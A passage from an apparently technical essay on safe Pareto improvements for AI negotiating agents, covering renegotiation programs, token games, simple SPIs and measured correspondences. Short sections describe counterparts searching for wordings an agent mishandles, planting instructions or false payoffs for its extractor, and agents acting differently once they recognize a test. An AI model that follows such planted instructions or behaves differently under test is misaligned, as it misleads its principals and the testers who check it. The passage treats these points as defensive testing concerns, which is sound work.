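These numbers apply either to one scenario or to the average over a population of scenarios. Checking each of the 101 threat scenarios separately to within 3 percentage points would take about 430,000 runs if the rates are near one half. The developer could instead draw a new scenario for each trial, but then the result would hold only for scenarios drawn in the same way. For example, testing 300 paraphrases of one restaurant threat would give little evidence about threats set in airports. Since further training can change how a model responds to cues, the developer should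 repeat the tests after every update.

### Counterparts who search for the right wording

Random tests measure an agent's average behavior, but a counterpart can choose the wording. Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of framings. A counterpart who tries 300 random framings on a copy of the agent has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it mishandles, by the same calculation as for certification. A systematic search may take far fewer attempts. Once the counterpart finds a framing that works, it can use it every time.

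One defense is to stop the counterpart from choosing the wording. The principals could agree on a fixed description of the transformed game, or exchange moves in a structured form instead of prose. Bob can't do this with threats, because the threatener writes them and his pipeline still has to read the text. A threatener could try to mislead the extractor, for instance by stating false payoffs or adding instructions for it. Testers should therefore search for bad framings as well as sample typical ones.

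An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Scenarios about burning exactly as much money as an ad campaign would cost are unusual enough that an agent could recognize them as tests. The canonical form reduces this problem because the deciding model receives the same table in a test and in a real negotiation. The extractor still receives the original text, so testers should include records of real negotiations in their tests.

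### Letting the other side check

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each commission can see the other's instructions and that a contract binds both to follow them. If the agents are software, the principals could exchange the programs. But Alice can't learn whether Bob's agent treats two games alike by reading billions of network weights.

A pipeline makes this easier because Alice doesn't have to understand the whole network. She can read the code that removes dominated actions, normalizes payoffs and sorts the table. If the deciding model receives identical text and uses the same seed, she doesn't need to test whether it is consistent across descriptions. She needs extensive tests only for the language-model steps that translate in either direction. Alice would have to test all of a model that learned consistency through training.

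Letting others test the agent can make it easier to manipulate. If Bob gives Alice a copy to test, she can find out how often it gives in and search for framings that exploit it. An independent auditor could run the tests instead and tell her only whether the agent passed. The auditor would also have to confirm that Bob deploys the version it tested, that nobody overrides the pipeline's choice, and that the agent gets its random numbers from the seed Bob committed to.

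## Schemes that ask less of the agent

Pipelines and training are meant to make an agent play two games the same way. Principals could also pick a scheme in which the agent only plays the default game, or one in which it hardly matters how the agent plays the new game.

### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, leave the default game alone and improve its outcome afterwards. They call this *renegotiation*. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. Inside it is a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players. When two such programs meet, each does the following:

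1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
2. It works out which outcome the two default programs would reach against each other.
3. It looks up the replacement for that outcome in both renegotiation functions.
4. If the two replacements are the same, it plays its part of the replacement. If they differ, it plays its part of the default outcome.

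In their example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. There are three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants pick the same one. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, both get 0.

If each person expects the other to give way, the assistants pick slots 1 and 2 and nobody meets. If both renegotiation functions replace every mismatch with slot 3, the same choices give each person a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Nothing changes when both assistants pick slot 1.

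The assistants never see a second game. They pick a slot from the original prompt, and ordinary code then improves whatever outcome they reach, so it doesn't matter how sensitive the models are to labels, stories or payoff scale. Sampling is also less of a problem, because the guarantee holds in every case and not just on average.

Both programs have to arrive at the same default outcome, which can be difficult with language models. The deterministic programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues consider for simplicity do this automatically. But if each side runs both models with its own random draws, one side may find a mismatch where the other finds an agreement. The two sides could share their random seeds, or let one trusted computer run both models once. The theory also assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs and can recognize a renegotiating program from its code.

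Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study a related scheme in which players reveal what they would have done by default and commit to playing some function of it. If all players can do this credibly, an SPI exists whenever some outcome of the reduced game can be Pareto-improved. The proof needs no assumption about isomorphic games. As examples of players who could reveal a default, they give people who plan to copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. A principal with a software agent could run the agent on the default game and publish its choice. If only one player can reveal its default, the others face a new game, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld again need an assumption about how those players play it.

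### Bolder defaults

Renegotiation improves on any given pair of defaults, but principals who know about it may choose different defaults. Suppose Player 1 thinks that the other assistant will pick slot 2 with probability p and slot 1 otherwise. Without renegotiation, an assistant that picks slot 1 earns Player 1 an average of 3(1 − p), and one that picks slot 2 earns p, so slot 1 is better only if p is below 3/4. With renegotiation, picking slot 1 earns 3 − 2p and picking slot 2 earns 1, so slot 1 is better unless p is exactly 1. Both principals therefore have a reason to deploy assistants that always insist on their preferred slot. If both do, the assistants end up in slot 3 and each principal gets 1, which leaves a principal who would otherwise have got 3 worse off.

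In Chicken, both principals can lose, as they did in the earlier example where a clash became worth 0. The result depends on what replaces the clash. If the principals know this when they choose how bold their agents are, the symmetric equilibrium looks like this:

| Payoff to each player after a clash | Chance that each agent dares | Average for each player |
|---|---|---|
| −9 (no renegotiation) | 1/6 | 2.67 |
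| 0 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

So replacing the clash with a milder one hurts both principals unless the milder one is worth more than 2.67, the average they would have had anyway. Above that value, every play nominally ends in a clash, and both principals do better than before.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer. They assume that each player maximizes expected utility given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other programs. They show that a player never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation to its default, the program it would otherwise have used. The main condition is that the player is certain nobody will punish it for this. That is, if two programs fail to renegotiate, the counterpart's program must treat the player's program exactly as it would have treated the default. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source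 bargaining*, a less technical account of the same work, describes the condition as no player believing that the others will bargain more aggressively because it added renegotiation. The players also commit simultaneously, so nobody can wait to see who will renegotiate before choosing a default.

The condition is plausible, since a counterpart gains nothing by punishing. But it only concerns how a given program responds to one player's change, so everyone could still expect renegotiation and submit a bolder default from the start, as in the table. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a lower limit on what each player gets, however bold the defaults are, but they do not compare how bold the defaults are with and without renegotiation.

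This limit is called the *Pareto meet minimum*. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Each player's limit is its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, so the limit is 1 for each person.

The players can reach this limit without agreeing on a replacement in advance. Each program announces a set of acceptable replacements, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Suppose Player 1 would accept only slot 1. Adding slot 3 doesn't hurt Player 1. If Player 2 accepts slot 1, the rule still picks slot 1 over slot 3, because it is better for Player 1 and equally good for Player 2. If Player 2 accepts slot 3 but not slot 1, they meet in slot 3, which is better than not meeting. Player 2 has the same reason to add slot 3, and once both have added it, each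 gets at least 1. This argument doesn't extend to Player 1 adding slot 2, because a counterpart that would have accepted slot 1 would then have a reason to refuse slot 1.

Sometimes a program has to adjust its set to the other program's set. Suppose the two sides would otherwise settle on a coin flip between slot 1 and no meeting, which is worth 1.5 to Player 1 and 0.5 to Player 2. If Player 1's program always accepted slot 3, the rule might pick that instead, and Player 1 would get only 1. The program can avoid this by adding only outcomes that are at least as good for Player 1 as the settlement it would otherwise reach.

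Everyone gets at least the limit if a similar no-punishment condition holds for these sets and players accept more outcomes when doing so leaves them no worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher limit holds in general. Under some beliefs, players do barely better than this limit, even after many rounds of renegotiation.

The limit protects against catastrophe in some games and is useless in others. In the less technical account, two countries either divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war in which each loses 50. The limit is 0, the payoff to a country that gives up the whole territory without a fight, so it rules out the war. In Chicken the limit is 1, well below the 2.67 that the players average by default. In the full Demand Game it is −5, which is worse than war. Invading an unarmed neighbor counts as efficient in that game because no other outcome gives the invader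 as much. The limit therefore does not guarantee that principals will do at least as well as they would have without renegotiation.

This requires each principal to choose its agent as if nobody would renegotiate. A developer could help by fixing the agent before anyone agrees to the scheme and by keeping any mention of the scheme out of the agent's prompt. Retraining the agent later raises the same problem as it does for surrogate goals.

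### Token games

Renegotiation works best when each side can inspect the other's program. A *token game* needs much less access. In the 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate it with two countries that dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each country can claim all of it or only the disputed part, by navy or by announcement. Claiming all of it is strictly dominated, which leaves this game:

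| | Announce | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If both countries expect to get nearly 5, no fixed agreement will satisfy them, because the highest total in the whole game is 7. Instead, each country writes a token move on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They have already committed to a real action, or a lottery over real actions, for each pair of tokens. For example, if only the first country writes "Token Navy", they hold a lottery over two of the dominated outcomes, worth (8, −1) with probability 2/3 and (−1, 8) with probability 1/3. This gives them 5 and 2 on average. The lotteries are meant to turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

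| | Token Announce | Token Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Announce** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Token Navy** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

The workshop version of the paper has −5.5 in the bottom right cell, but the formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve by flipping a fair coin between (2, 2) and (−10, −10). With −5.5, the games are not isomorphic, and the chance that a country chooses the navy in the mixed equilibrium falls from 23% to 19%.

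Everyone can see afterwards which tokens the countries chose and whether they kept their promises. Public random numbers or a cryptographic coin flip prevent cheating in the lottery. A court could enforce such an agreement, or a country could keep it to protect its reputation. Nobody has to examine how a representative makes decisions. The payoffs are also real, so the countries can play the token game themselves, and no agent has to pretend that a harmless clash is a war.

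But the lotteries guarantee an improvement only on average. A country that would have won 5 by default can end up with −1. Tokens that each lead to one fixed real outcome avoid this risk, but fewer games allow them.

In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players add other promises, such as the payments in the earlier token version of Chicken. In that example, Player 2 has a third action, Concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, since swerving is always better. But if the tokens come out as "dare" for Player 1 and "swerve" for Player 2, the players play Dare and Concede, and Player 1 pays 3 to Player 2, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both tokens are "swerve", they again play Dare and Concede, but Player 1 pays 4.

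An outcome that is too good can spoil the isomorphism, so players can also promise to burn some of their own payoff. In one example, a default outcome is worth 4 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, and its token counterpart must be worth 5 and 0. The players can reach an outcome worth 5 to each, so Player 2 promises to burn 5, leaving them with 0, the same as by default. In two-player games where ordinary tokens don't allow an SPI, burning can make one possible, but only one player can gain from it.

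The third addition, described earlier, is to sell an outsider a payment that depends on the outcome. Besides ruling out earlier commitments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer can't influence play and that the price doesn't change what the players expect of each other. An escrow account could hide the price until the game is over. If no outsider is willing to estimate probabilities, two groups playing separate games could swap these payments instead.

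### What to call a token

All of these token games rely on Assumption 2, except where one fixed agreement would be good enough. Tokens seem at first like a bad choice for language models, because some models played very differently when bare symbols replaced the story.

However, a token means only what the players have agreed it means, so they can call it anything. The countries could call their tokens "Navy" and "Announce", list them in the usual order and keep the story about the seaway. In the unarmed Demand Game, by contrast, the new actions are different acts in the world, and describing them in the old words would be misleading.

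The payoffs can stay the same too if the players sell the bad outcomes to an outsider. Each player then gets its original payoff plus a fixed share of the price. If that share is held in escrow, the prompt can list the original payoffs and add only an explanation that the moves are tokens. None of the experiments described earlier shows whether such an explanation changes how a model plays.

The principals could avoid even that by showing the agent the default game and applying the token agreement to whatever it chooses. The agent plays only one game, as in renegotiation, so its sensitivity to wording can't break the correspondence. And because the principals' real payoffs are isomorphic to the original ones, bolder agents gain no new advantage, unlike in the renegotiation examples. Assumption 2 then applies only to the principals, when they choose their agents. They might still choose bolder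 agents because the numbers look less frightening, but they would have no new incentive to. However, fewer games allow such a scheme than allow renegotiation, which can replace one bad outcome without changing the others.

### Simple SPIs

An SPI is *simple* if every outcome of the new game, after removing dominated actions, is at least as good for every principal as every outcome of the reduced default game, and some default outcome is strictly worse. This comparison doesn't require matching outcomes one by one, so Assumption 2 isn't needed. For example, committing both players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that any SPI that follows from the two assumptions is either simple or based on an isomorphism.

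Conflicts in which both sides hope to win rarely allow a simple SPI. In both the seaway dispute and Chicken with Concede, a simple SPI would have to give each side at least 5, but the highest total the two sides can get is 7 in the first and 8 in the second. If the players can make payments, the test is whether their best payoffs in the reduced game add up to no more than the highest total in the full game.

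To see how often each scheme works, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff independently between 0 and 1.

| Scheme | Games that allow an SPI |
|---|---|
| Altered payoffs for the representatives, as in the Demand Game | 6.4% |
| Altered payoffs, with payments between principals | 12.1% |
| Simple SPIs | 7.5% |
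| Simple SPIs, with payments | 10.1% |
| Token games | 9.0% |
| Token games, with burned utility | 10.6% |
| Token games, with payments | 46.3% |

Any game that allows a simple SPI also allows a token game that moves every payoff slightly toward the better agreement, so the token figures include the simple cases. Without payments or burning, relying on isomorphic play adds only 1.5 percentage points, which is a strong reason to look for a simple SPI before worrying about how consistent an agent is.

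With payments, isomorphic play adds 36 points. But in 33% of all games, token games with payments can make only one player strictly better off. The other player has no gain to offset a loss if the agents deviate, so in most of the extra cases that player needs the agents to match their default play exactly.

Random payoffs are a poor model of real conflicts, so these percentages don't predict how often negotiators will find an SPI. They are more useful for comparing schemes, but a scheme that works more often may also give the players more to disagree about. With altered payoffs, the two players nearly always prefer the same SPI when one exists. With token games and payments, they prefer different SPIs in more than 60% of the games where the scheme can benefit both.

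Simple SPIs still depend on Assumption 1, so they can fail if an agent would have chosen a dominated action by default. Also removing actions that are dominated by a random mixture of other actions yields more simple SPIs, raising their share from 7.5% to 10.0%. But agents would then have to avoid these actions too, and the actions are harder to recognize as dominated.

### Measured correspondences

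Principals don't have to rely on either assumption if they know something else about how their agents' choices are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) start from any set of games and any stated outcome correspondences between them. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is better in every combination of outcomes that fits all the correspondences. "Better" can mean for everyone or for just one principal.

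They give rules for deriving new correspondences by chaining two, reversing one, or intersecting two that link the same games. If one correspondence implies that war in the old game becomes either a harmless clash or a win for Alice, and another implies that it becomes either a harmless clash or a win for Bob, then intersecting them shows that it must become a harmless clash. For arbitrary correspondences, these rules do not always yield every improvement, and the general problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The rules do yield every improvement that follows from assumptions of a certain regular form, including the usual ones about dominated actions and isomorphic games.

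Nothing in this framework requires the correspondences to come from theory, so principals could try to measure them. Take the Chicken game in which only the clash changes, from −9 to 0. Suppose tests with shared seeds show that Player 1's agent makes the same choice in both games. Player 2's agent never dares in the new game if it would have swerved in the old one, but it sometimes swerves where it would have dared. Player 1 then gets:

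| Default choices (Player 1, Player 2) | Player 1 by default | Player 1 in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9 | 0 or 5 |
| Dare, swerve | 5 | 5 |
| Swerve, dare | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3 | 3 |

The new game is a safe improvement for Player 1 even though Player 2's agent violates Assumption 2. It isn't one for Player 2, who may get 3 instead of 5 because its own agent is cautious. So a principal needs its own agent to be consistent, but only needs the other agent not to become bolder.

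Tests can't show that a correspondence always holds, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework doesn't include probabilities, but one can add them. If each measured correspondence fails in at most 1% of plays, a conclusion that uses two of them fails in at most 2%. In this example, a failure lowers Player 1's payoff by at most 5, so the average loss is at most 0.1 per play. If clashes would have happened once in 36 plays, replacing them raises Player 1's payoff by an average of at least 0.25 per play, so Player 1 still gains overall.

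A measured correspondence covers only the games, prompts and version of the agent that somebody tested. Assumption 2 covers infinitely many games, which makes it both very useful and very hard to satisfy. A few measured correspondences may be enough for a principal with one agreement in mind. If there are five games with four outcomes each, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations of outcomes, so it doesn't matter that the rules might miss something.

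Here is what each scheme requires:

| Scheme | What the agent must do | What the principals must commit to | What the other side must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered payoffs or surrogate goals | Play the new game like the default game, with payoffs its principal doesn't share | Giving these instructions and not overriding the agent | How the agent decides |
| Token games | Play the token game like the default game, with real payoffs | An action, payment or loss for each token outcome | The tokens and what the players did afterwards |
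| Token games with an outside buyer | The same, with payoffs that differ only by a constant | Cooperating and paying the buyer, with no other commitments before the sale | The tokens, actions and payments |
| Renegotiation | Play only the default game | Replacing bad outcomes, and choosing the agent as if nobody would renegotiate | The program, or the agent's default choice |
| Token agreement applied to default play | Play only the default game | Replacing every outcome so that the payoffs stay isomorphic | The agent's default choice and what the players did afterwards |
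| Simple SPIs | Avoid dominated actions | An agreement that beats every outcome of the reduced default game | Whether the players kept the agreement |
| Measured correspondences | Behave as it did in the tests | Deploying the version that somebody tested | The test results and the deployed version |
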